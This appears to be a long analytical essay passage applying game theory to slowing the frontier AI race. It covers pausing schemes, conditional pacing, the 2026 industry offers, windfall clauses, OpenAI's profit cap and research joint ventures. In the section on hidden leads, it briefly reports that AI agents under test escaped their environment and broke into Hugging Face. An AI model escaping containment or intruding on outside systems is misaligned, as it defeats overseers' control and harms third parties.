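The first three do not need a government. Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start and the least reliable. A developer can run its own tests so that its model stays below the danger threshold, and a single company that ignores the scheme may cause severe harm. A pausing agreement adds penalties, but a developer can pay them and carry on. Such an agreement may also break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies might avoid that problem by each signing a separate contract with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

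Alaga and Schuett consider a shared auditor the most promising of the versions that firms could set up themselves. The auditor applies the same tests and thresholds to every firm, and its access to the models lets it check to some extent whether a developer has really paused. In mechanism design terms, it is the trusted mediator of the revelation principle. Getting companies to accept it is difficult because its decisions could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett expect companies to agree only if they trust the auditor, the tests are objective and their main competitors join, and think they might refuse even then.

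The scheme also leaves open what counts as failing and which other models are similar enough to pause. Without a definition of similarity, a company with weaker or differently designed models could argue that the pause does not apply to it and use the time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett note that a company that is behind might even want to trigger a pause for this reason, particularly if each developer has its own auditor.

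### Pacing without a contract

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace without a contract or auditor. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed) and change it at any moment. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*.

Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of a race by its effective hazard, the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, danger. Pacing together pays at least as much as racing together if

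effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where α and β are again the rates at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5. If the firms are level and both race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a year. If both pace themselves at half speed, profits grow at 0.1. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to growth, and it is worth the danger only if the rate of disaster is below 0.1, or roughly a 10 percent chance each year. If the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, pacing is worth five times a year's current profit. Racing is worth 5.6 times a year's current profit if the rate of disaster is 0.08, and 4.5 times if it is 0.12.

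The same figure, 0.1, is the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium. Below it, pacing cannot last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff for itself by speeding up, whatever its rival does. But a hazard above 0.1 is not enough to rule out a race. Consider a firm that is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold, and faces a rival that never slows down. If the firm races, its profits grow at 0.2 a year, less the hazard. If it slows to half speed, they grow at only 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, but it is safe until its rival catches up. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.15, which is (1 − *g*)α. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities as follows:

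| Effective hazard per year | Which equilibria exist |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, which uses different parameters, a leader slows until its rival has caught up, then races again because the rival is still racing. It ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. Although this loss is small, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will not slow down.

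A conditional promise can move the firms to the better equilibrium. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either races, both race forever after. The threat to race is credible because, in this range, racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

If one firm is ahead, the other races until it catches up, while the leader eventually slows down or stops to wait. This kind of pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, which it may find harder to accept than a common speed limit.

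Firms that could have kept to a safe pace from the start may be unable to return to one later. If both firms are already above the safety threshold, they must stop completely until safety research catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.12, two level firms will wait only if the pause takes less than about five and a half months, and will otherwise race on.

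### What a hidden lead does to a promise

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how far its rival has progressed. In reality, AI companies see the models their rivals release but not those still in development. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival paces. If safety research moves at half of top speed and the lag is a year, the cheat gains a lead equal to six months' work at top speed. The rival can then start racing, but it cannot exceed top speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable because the lead is larger and the punishment starts later.

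How long a lag a promise can survive depends on the danger. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 30 percent and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's condition gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 6 months |
| 0.11 | 13 months |
| 0.12 | 2.4 years |
| 0.14 | 7.5 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

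Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. At a hazard of 0.105, a seven-month lag is already enough for the promise to fail.

The model with a lag assumes that a system creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with an unreleased model escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. This suggests that a system can be dangerous before it is deployed. If so, a firm that races in secret runs the risk before it earns the profit, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive than the table implies.

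Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. Pacing is possible in more cases when rivals learn of a firm's progress sooner, because a firm that starts to race can expect a quick response.

### The offers of 2026

During 2026 several AI companies and their staff called for something of this kind. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) traces the calls to early June, when Anthropic urged that development slow down or stop for a time. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Anthropic had also said the world needs a system for deciding collectively when to slow. Such statements help in an assurance game because a company can use them to tell rivals it would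 prefer a joint slowdown, but a company that intended to keep racing could make them just as easily.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. By mid-September 1,386 people had signed. The letter addresses the weak point in any conditional promise, which is the need to check what rivals are doing. Most signatories have no power to commit their employers, though Amodei, who can commit Anthropic, also signed.

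Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government support for legal reasons.
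- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, letting outsiders look inside the company, whether or not its rivals did the same. The second step would limit speed and depends on the other companies, so Anthropic proposed to negotiate about pace.

The replies came quickly. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. Their heads committed themselves to different things:

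| Who replied | What he offered or supported | What it would add to a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on pacing and promised evaluators with similar access | A second company open to inspection |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own idea that rivals review each other's models before release | Earlier sight of rivals' models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct, said the details needed work, and pointed to his proposal for an industry standards body | A possible shared auditor |

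*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes the proposals Musk and Hassabis made in July. Under Musk's, developers would give competitors early access to a new model so that the competitors could look for security risks. Rivals would see the model sooner, but only once it was nearly ready for release. Hassabis proposed a body that would test frontier models before release, much like Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor. To fill that auditor's role, the body would also need the power to make every developer pause when one model failed.

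Altman's promise is the most definite of the three, and it matches Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. These evaluators could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if they are allowed to tell rivals or the public how capable the unreleased models are. The tasks Amodei lists concern safety practices, incidents and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). An evaluator could do all of them well without telling rivals how far ahead the company is.

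None of the three replies included a definite offer to hold to a stated pace if the others did. A working contract would have to define that pace, specify how to measure it, set a penalty for exceeding it, and include everyone who could win the race. The Business Times points out that the American companies face strong competition from Chinese firms, and that antitrust enforcers might not allow a coordinated slowdown.

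Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He gives this as a reason to act now, but it also makes a promise harder to keep. Suppose that it doubles the top speed of capability research in the example above, while safety research continues at its old pace. The lowest hazard at which pacing can hold then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, and the hazard above which racing stops being an equilibrium rises from 0.15 to 0.45. If safety research also doubles its speed, the cutoffs still rise to 0.2 and 0.3. If the danger rises less than the cutoffs do, firms that could once have paced together may no longer be able to.

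Amodei does not rely on promises alone. He calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage of the essay to attack it.

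## The view that the winnings should be shared

Sharing the winnings changes the prize, whereas a conditional promise restrains firms by threatening them with a renewed race. A firm that would still gain something from the technology by coming second has less reason to cut its safety work to come first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race becomes safer as the enmity between the teams falls. A designer may not be able to make rivals less hostile, but can change how much a firm loses by coming second.

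### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away a set share of any extremely large profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out a version that AI companies could sign, mainly to spread the benefits of AI to people who might otherwise lose by it, such as workers it replaces.

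Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, except that it measures a company's yearly profits against gross world product (GWP), the output of the whole world economy:

| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If gross world product (GWP) is $268 trillion, a company that earns $5 trillion in profit owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of that profit. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of GWP that year and would have owed nothing.

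Companies might sign because the obligation is remote. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, signing would cost the firm about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, it would get public goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps a lower risk that a government will seize its assets. But the cost rises steeply as the profits become nearer and more likely. By the same calculation, a firm with a 10 percent chance of reaching those profits in ten years would give up about $170 billion by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regard the project as urgent.

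### How a pledge makes the leader safer

Bova and colleagues added the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a leader with a lead of Δ and an enmity of *e* can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* before its rival prefers to overtake. Bova and colleagues introduce the pledged share, τ, which is the part of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, *e*<sub>wc</sub>, which measures how much firms dislike seeing the money go to the causes the clause funds. At a donation enmity of 0, firms like the donation as much as winning the money themselves, and at 1 they find it as bad as a disaster.

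A safe victory is then worth 1 − τ*e*<sub>wc</sub> to the winner. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*, because firms now compete only for the part of the prize that the winner keeps. Dividing the gap by the value of winning gives the effective enmity:

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*e*<sub>wc</sub>)

The leader's safety is Δ divided by this number, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 and a donation enmity of 0.2, the results are:

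| Pledged share | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A leader that pledges to give away 80 percent of the prize if it wins does more than three times as well as one that would keep everything. Without the pledge, there is a 75 percent chance that a disaster destroys the prize, so the leader is giving up most of a prize it would probably never have had. It also gets some value from the donation, because it partly shares the aims of the causes. The leader does best by pledging about 79 percent, the smallest share that lets it be completely safe.

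Small pledges do little to make a race safer, and even one that is generous by the standards of charity may be too small. The schedule proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues takes about a tenth of a $5 trillion profit, which in this example raises safety from 25 to 27 percent. Because its top rate is 50 percent, it could never quite raise safety to 45 percent here, however large the profit.

The choice of causes matters too. In this example, the leader can gain from a suitable pledge if donation enmity is below 0.8. Firms that have a say in where the money goes should be willing to pledge more, although the public may then trust the arrangement less.

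### Who has to sign, and when

In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, as in an assurance contract. Without this condition, a firm could refuse to sign, keep the whole prize if it won, and still benefit from a signatory's donations if it lost. Because one refusal cancels the clause for everyone, each firm only has to compare a race in which all have pledged with one in which none has.

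Firms can sign a sharing clause early, before anyone knows who is ahead, or late, when everyone knows. An early clause must work for any lead, however small, so only a pledge of the entire prize guarantees complete safety. Bova and colleagues' standard case has two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Each expects a payoff of about 0.58 from racing, so both gain by pledging everything if their donation enmity is below about 0.42. This limit rises with more rivals or greater enmity, because racing is then worth less to the firms.

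A clause signed late, once the firms know their positions, can match the pledge to the actual lead, so the winner usually keeps something. If donation enmity is 0.5 or less and the leader is not already completely safe, some late clause makes both firms better off. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to leave once they knew their positions.

That conclusion looks too strong for their standard case. Suppose both firms have pledged everything and donation enmity is 0.2. The leader can expect 0.8 under the clause, but would do better without it if its lead were more than 0.4, which happens 64 percent of the time. Leaving would do limited harm to safety, since a leader that far ahead would choose a safety level above 0.8 anyway, but the intended recipients of the money would lose all of it.

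### Deploying at an expected loss

Sharing can also stop firms from releasing a technology that they expect to harm them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an updated draft of *The Suicide Region*, considers two players who can each deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability π. Success creates a value *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Failure does damage *D* to each player, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

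- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

If the cost is 1, the success rate 0.8, the damage 10, the follower's share 0.1 and the technology worth 3, the leader expects −0.84 and the follower −1.76. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. As in the race of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the damage cancels out of the comparison between leading and following.

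Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It starts at the value above which a player prefers to lead and ends at the value above which leading is profitable:

| Follower's share | A player prefers to lead above | Leading is profitable above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 4.17 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.35 | 4.17 | 5.77 |
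| 0.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

A share of 0.4 just closes the interval. The value at which it closes, 6.25, is also the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. In general, the necessary share is

(1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*),

which approaches one half as the damage grows. Smaller shares still help by making players wait for a more valuable technology, but a share of a quarter leaves the interval as wide as no sharing at all.

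These results depend on each player believing that if it holds back, the other will deploy. If each trusted the other to wait, waiting would be worth 0 and neither would choose to lose 0.84. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its rival to keep accelerating.

Sharing the winnings also fails if each player thinks the other is careless. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. It believes that leading would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1, which is worth 1 to it and cancels the cost of deployment. It then prefers to lead however little the technology is worth, even if the follower gets half. Tan notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified their companies' work with arguments of this kind.

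### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried a one-company version of the windfall clause. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It promised Microsoft a portion of future profits, up to 100 times an initial investment of $1 billion. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that a cap on returns would remove the temptation to pursue unlimited profit by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

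For extremely large profits, a cap is stricter than the schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, because investors receive nothing beyond it. But the cap bound only OpenAI, and it limited investors' returns when the company needed far more of their money. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a conventional business without profit caps. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on a new structure that removed the cap. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), said it had secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

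The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the new company's stock, so it shares in ordinary profits as well as enormous ones. But it receives a much smaller share of enormous profits than it would have under a cap. If both firms in the example above pledged a quarter of the prize, the leader's safety would rise only from 25 to 32 percent. The Foundation also formally controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who must put the mission first also answer for investors' returns.

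### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to help a safety-conscious rival instead of competing with it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. It left the details to case-by-case agreements.

The race model shows both the appeal and the weakness of such a promise. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, a leader that trusts the runner-up to stand aside can be completely safe. The runner-up gains by making the promise, because its payoff then rises from 0.05 to 0.2. But once the leader has slowed down to be safe, the runner-up can break its word, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and earn almost 0.8. To have a reason to keep its promise, the runner-up needs either a penalty for breaking it or a large share of the leader's winnings, and the charter specified neither.

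In April, just after Altman published new principles for OpenAI, Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* quotes the passage closest to the old promise. In it, OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The passage doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular action or time. OpenAI's charter was still on its website in June 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposed shared safety standards and defended commercial competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power.

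### Stakes in rivals

A firm also loses less from defeat if it owns part of the winner. Suppose a 25 percent stake makes up a quarter of the difference between losing and winning. In the same example, the runner-up's enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the leader can raise its safety from 25 to 33 percent. A leader's stake in the runner-up doesn't have this effect, because the runner-up's temptation to overtake is what limits the leader's safety.

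Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors and also develops its own models. Microsoft's stake gives it a reason not to rush if OpenAI is ahead, but OpenAI would have no similar reason if Microsoft were ahead. Investor.bg's *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI* reports that the two companies revised their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, now up to a limit, while Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032, though no longer exclusively.

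The revision also removed a clause that would have let OpenAI restrict Microsoft's access to its future technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Under that clause, losing the race would have hurt Microsoft more just when the prize was largest. Removing it should weaken Microsoft's motive to race, although the limit on shared revenue has the opposite effect.

### Whether the winner would pay

A company that owes a windfall donation would by definition be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might find loopholes, defeat its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* finds a weakness in what the proposal's intended recipients could obtain under English law, through damages or an order to perform the contract.

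The pledge makes the race safer only if the firms believe it will be paid, so doubts about payment make the race less safe long before the money is due. In the example, a pledge of 80 percent allows complete safety if both firms trust it. Safety falls to 76 percent if both think there is a 10 percent chance that the winner will keep everything, and to 38 percent if they think the chance is 50 percent. A larger pledge can make up for some distrust. If the firms pledge the entire prize, the leader can still be completely safe when the chance of default is as high as 21 percent.

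O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several protections. The contract could count the profits of all a company's subsidiaries, so that moving money between them would not reduce what the company owes. It could make the company pay the legal costs of the body that distributes the money, and give that body access to any AI that would help the company in court. That body could also own part of the company from the start. This last protection seems the strongest, since a winner would have to take the shares back instead of just not paying.

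OpenAI's cap failed before the company had won anything, and without anyone defying a court. Investors offered money on the condition that the cap be removed, and the parties renegotiated. A durable pledge therefore needs someone who has the power to refuse changes and nothing to gain from allowing them.

### Whether anyone would still develop the technology

Sharing weakens the incentive to win, and so may weaken the incentive to develop anything useful. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that their clause applies only to profits that are too unlikely to influence most investment today, and that it lets the company keep at least half of each additional dollar. This is a good defence of a clause that limited, but the pledges that calm the race in Bova and colleagues' model are much larger. That model can't show whether such pledges would discourage development, because it assumes that somebody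 always builds the technology.

Loury's patent race, in which firms choose how much to spend, is more informative. In the earlier example, two firms spent about 50 in total, although 16 would have been best for them. Moderate sharing corrects this waste, since the firms spend 16 if the loser receives 40 percent of the prize. Equal sharing delays the invention too long, because the firms spend only 10 and the average wait rises from 6.3 years to 9.9.

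The margin for error is smaller in Tan's model. At a share of 0.4, players deploy once the technology is worth 6.25. At 0.45 they wait until it is worth 12.5, and at 0.5 neither ever wants to go first, because the follower gets the same reward without paying the cost. Tan considers some excess delay a useful safety margin, since lost time is recoverable and a catastrophe may not be. That argument is persuasive if the possible damage is enormous. If the damage is moderate and the technology would cure diseases, people also die because of the delay.

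### Rivals who do not sign

If every competitor must sign, one refusal cancels the clause. If the clause binds only those who sign, its effect depends on who stays out. In the earlier two-firm example, if only the leader pledges 80 percent of its winnings, safety rises from 25 to about 63 percent, because the runner-up knows that most of the leader's winnings will go to causes it likes. If only the runner-up pledges, safety rises only to 26 percent. The runner-up would still get nothing if the leader won, so it is almost as keen to overtake as before.

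Signatories may also find it harder to raise money, because investors prefer companies that keep all their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could donate shares instead of cash, and sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. The prior claim protects these investors by making the donated shares worth less, so it also weakens the pledge.

Outsiders who race for power are the hardest to include. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that their clause shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of it with the winner. A company that loses a market may accept money as compensation, but in Tan's contest between the United States and China, the loser fears military and political domination, and a share of the winner's revenue would do little to prevent it.

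## The view that rivals should do part of the research together

Firms that agree to share the winnings of a race each do all their research alone. In a research joint venture, rival firms share the cost or the results of research but still compete in selling products. They avoid paying twice for the same experiment, and they can combine their different skills.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that AI companies could test each other's models for weaknesses that the developer's own staff miss, report accidents and near misses to each other, and lend each other computing power for safety work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. Six companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, though they have published few details of how this works. Felstead thinks companies can collaborate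 more closely through direct agreements, because these allow binding commitments and let engineers work together.

The partners remain rivals, however, so the result depends on what their contract rewards.

### When partners do more research than rivals

In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) asked whether two firms would do more research as partners or alone. In their model, each firm first chooses an amount of research *x*, which lowers its own production cost by *x* and its rival's by β*x*, where the spillover β is the share of the benefit that reaches the rival without payment. The firms then compete in selling the same product.

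In this kind of competition, a firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. If a firm does one more unit of research, its own sales change in proportion to 2 − β, because its cost falls by 1 and its rival's by β. The rival's sales change in proportion to 2β − 1. Profits follow sales, so a firm acting alone gives its research a weight of 2 − β. Partners who maximize their joint profit count both effects:

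(2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β.

This is more than 2 − β only if the spillover, β, is more than one half. When β is exactly one half, a firm's research doesn't change its rival's profit, so the partners have no reason to change how much they do. Below one half, each firm's research lowers the other's profit, so partners agree to do less of it.

For example, suppose that nobody would pay more than 95 for the product, the price falls by 1 with each unit sold, production costs start at 50 per unit, and *x* units of research cost *x*². The results are:

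| Spillover | Research by each firm acting alone | Research by each partner | Price if they act alone | Price if they are partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 55.5 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.9 | 14.1 | 55.5 | 48.1 |

Customers benefit from the partnership in the last row only because the partners still compete for sales. If they also agreed on how much to sell, each would do even more research (17.0 units), but the price would rise to 57.2.

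Partners can also raise the spillover to 1 by pooling their results. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) found that the effect depends on whether the partners set their research budgets jointly or separately. In the example, partners who pool their results do 18 units of research each if they set their budgets jointly. If they set them separately, each does only 6.4, because its research helps its rival as much as itself.

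These models concern production costs, so applying them to AI safety is an inference. Safety findings probably have a high spillover, because a method for detecting deception in one company's models may well work on another's, and an accident at one company can damage the whole industry. If so, companies that pool their safety findings and set their safety budgets together would probably do more safety research than if they acted alone.

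Capability research is closer to the low-spillover case, since companies keep their findings secret and use them to win customers. Companies would do less of it if they set their capability research budgets jointly but kept their findings to themselves. They would also do less if they pooled their findings but set budgets separately, much as in Gan's model, where immediate publication nearly stops the race. Setting budgets jointly and pooling findings would speed up capability research. A partnership that suits safety research could therefore be dangerous if it expanded to cover capabilities.

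### Who does the work

A joint research budget achieves little if each partner sends its weaker researchers to the joint project and keeps the best ones at home. Holmström (1982) analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose that three partners share a project's output equally, the output equals their total effort, and an effort of *e* costs a partner *e*²/2. One more unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs the partner *e*, so each should supply an effort of 1. But a partner receives only a third of what it adds, so it supplies an effort of only one third. The project produces 1 instead of 3, and each partner's net gain is 0.28 instead of 0.5.

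Unequal shares don't solve the problem. Each partner works efficiently only if it receives the full value of its last unit of effort, and three partners cannot all receive that if they divide exactly what they produce.

Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outside party, so that the partners' payments no longer have to add up to the output. Suppose the outsider takes the output and pays each partner the total minus 2. If everyone supplies an effort of 1, output is 3, each partner receives 1, and the outsider keeps nothing. If one partner slacks and output falls to 2.5, each partner receives 0.5 and the outsider keeps 1. Each partner now loses the full amount by which its slacking reduces output, so it does best to supply an effort of 1, whatever the others do. Unlike the inspector in the deposit scheme, the outsider needs to know only how much the team produced, not who slacked.

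However, the outsider profits when the team falls short, so it could secretly pay a partner to work less, as Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*. In the example, a partner that halves its effort loses 0.125 and the outsider gains 1, so any bribe between those amounts would leave both better off. The outsider also has to measure output, and it is easier to count the tests a team has run than to measure how much safer its research has made a model.

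### What partners keep to themselves

Partners also have a reason to hide what they already know. Suppose two partners each try to develop a product worth 100, which they will split if both succeed. One has know-how that gives it a 60 percent chance of success. The other has a 20 percent chance without that know-how and 60 percent with it. Their expected profits are:

| | Informed partner | Other partner | Total |
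|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how stays secret | 54 | 14 | 68 |
| Informed partner shares it | 42 | 42 | 84 |

If the informed partner shares its know-how, it loses 12 and the other partner gains 28, for a joint gain of 16. A fee between 12 and 28 would leave both better off, but it is hard to agree on one because a buyer cannot judge know-how before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards.

In *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (1992), Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington studied partners who first decide what knowledge to reveal and then work separately on the product. They identified conditions in which licensing fees lead the partners to both share their knowledge and put the right effort into development.

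Making the fee depend on success can also discourage a partner from selling worthless know-how. If the buyer in the example owes 33 only when it succeeds, a partner with real know-how expects to receive about 20, while one with worthless know-how expects less than 7. But the buyer then keeps less of the reward for succeeding and has less reason to work hard, which is the problem Holmström described.

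### How a partnership ends

Firms will hesitate to join a partnership they cannot leave on fair terms. When it ends, the shared assets should go to the partner that values them most, but each partner alone knows what they are worth to it. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a seller and a buyer with such private valuations cannot always reach the efficient outcome without outside money. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved that partners can reach it if their shares are equal enough. A seller gains by overstating what an asset is worth to it, and a buyer by understating it. A partner that owns half does not know in advance whether it will buy or sell, so a lie in either direction may cost it money.

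If two partners' values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one partner's share is *r*, efficient dissolution is possible when

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² ≤ 2/3.

The smaller share must therefore be at least 21 percent. If one partner owns everything, the parties need a subsidy of 1/6, the same as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller. With equal shares, it is enough to hold a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the winning bid.

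A common alternative is a buy-sell clause, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The partner who names the price has a reason to keep it fair, but not to reveal exactly what it thinks the venture is worth. In the example with equal shares, a partner that values the whole venture at *v* does best to name a price of 1/4 + *v*/2. If it values the venture at 1, it names 0.75 in the hope of buying at a low price, but loses the venture if the other partner values it at 0.8. The partner that values the venture less ends up with it one time in eight. The partner who names the price also does worse, getting 0.27 on average compared with 0.39 for the one who chooses, so each would rather wait for the other to start. A partner that is short of cash may have to sell at a price it thinks is too low.

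None of these rules can take back the know-how a firm has gained from a partner, so a research partnership also needs terms on what each firm may use after the partnership ends.

### Two proposals for AI developers

Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that shared investment in safety becomes more valuable as more developers take part. In Young's model, developers either keep their knowledge secret or add it to a common pool. Everybody benefits from the pool, but those who share get an extra benefit that grows with the pool's size.

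The argument depends on that extra benefit. Without it, a developer's contribution adds the same amount to the pool whether or not others contribute, and the developer can use the others' contributions without making its own, as in Holmström's team. Young supports the claim with intuition rather than a proof and suggests a small value for the extra benefit.

Young gives three conditions for an equilibrium in which every developer shares. The pool must grow fast enough with each contribution, audits must be affordable, and rivals' progress must hurt a developer enough for exclusion to be a credible punishment. But the more rivals' progress hurts, the faster the pool has to grow, so meeting the third condition makes the first harder to meet. The proof assumes that everyone can see who cheats, although audits in the model catch only 80 percent of the cheats they examine.

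A club that admits only contributors could create the extra benefit. Young sketches a consortium whose core members give one another their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Members would register their plans before each large training run and would lose access to the pool within 72 hours of a confirmed violation. Full membership might require a fifth of the leading companies' computing capacity and 80 percent of the best performance on standard tests.

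However, members who pool their model weights share capabilities as well as safety improvements. The payoffs in Young's model don't include the chance of an accident, so the model doesn't settle whether the faster progress would be worth the risk. If members still raced after pooling their weights, they would race from nearly equal positions, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

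Kapelko's matchmaker would help companies cooperate and charge them for the safety research that their cooperation makes necessary. Suppose two companies would gain 20 between them by sharing data, and arranging the deal themselves would cost 10. If the matchmaker charges 4 in total, each company gains 8, compared with 5 from a direct deal. Once they know each other, the companies could save 2 each by leaving the matchmaker out of the next deal. To deter this, the matchmaker would exclude any company it caught from later deals. If there is one deal a year and the matchmaker always notices, the threat works as long as a company values next year's profit at more than a fifth of this year's.

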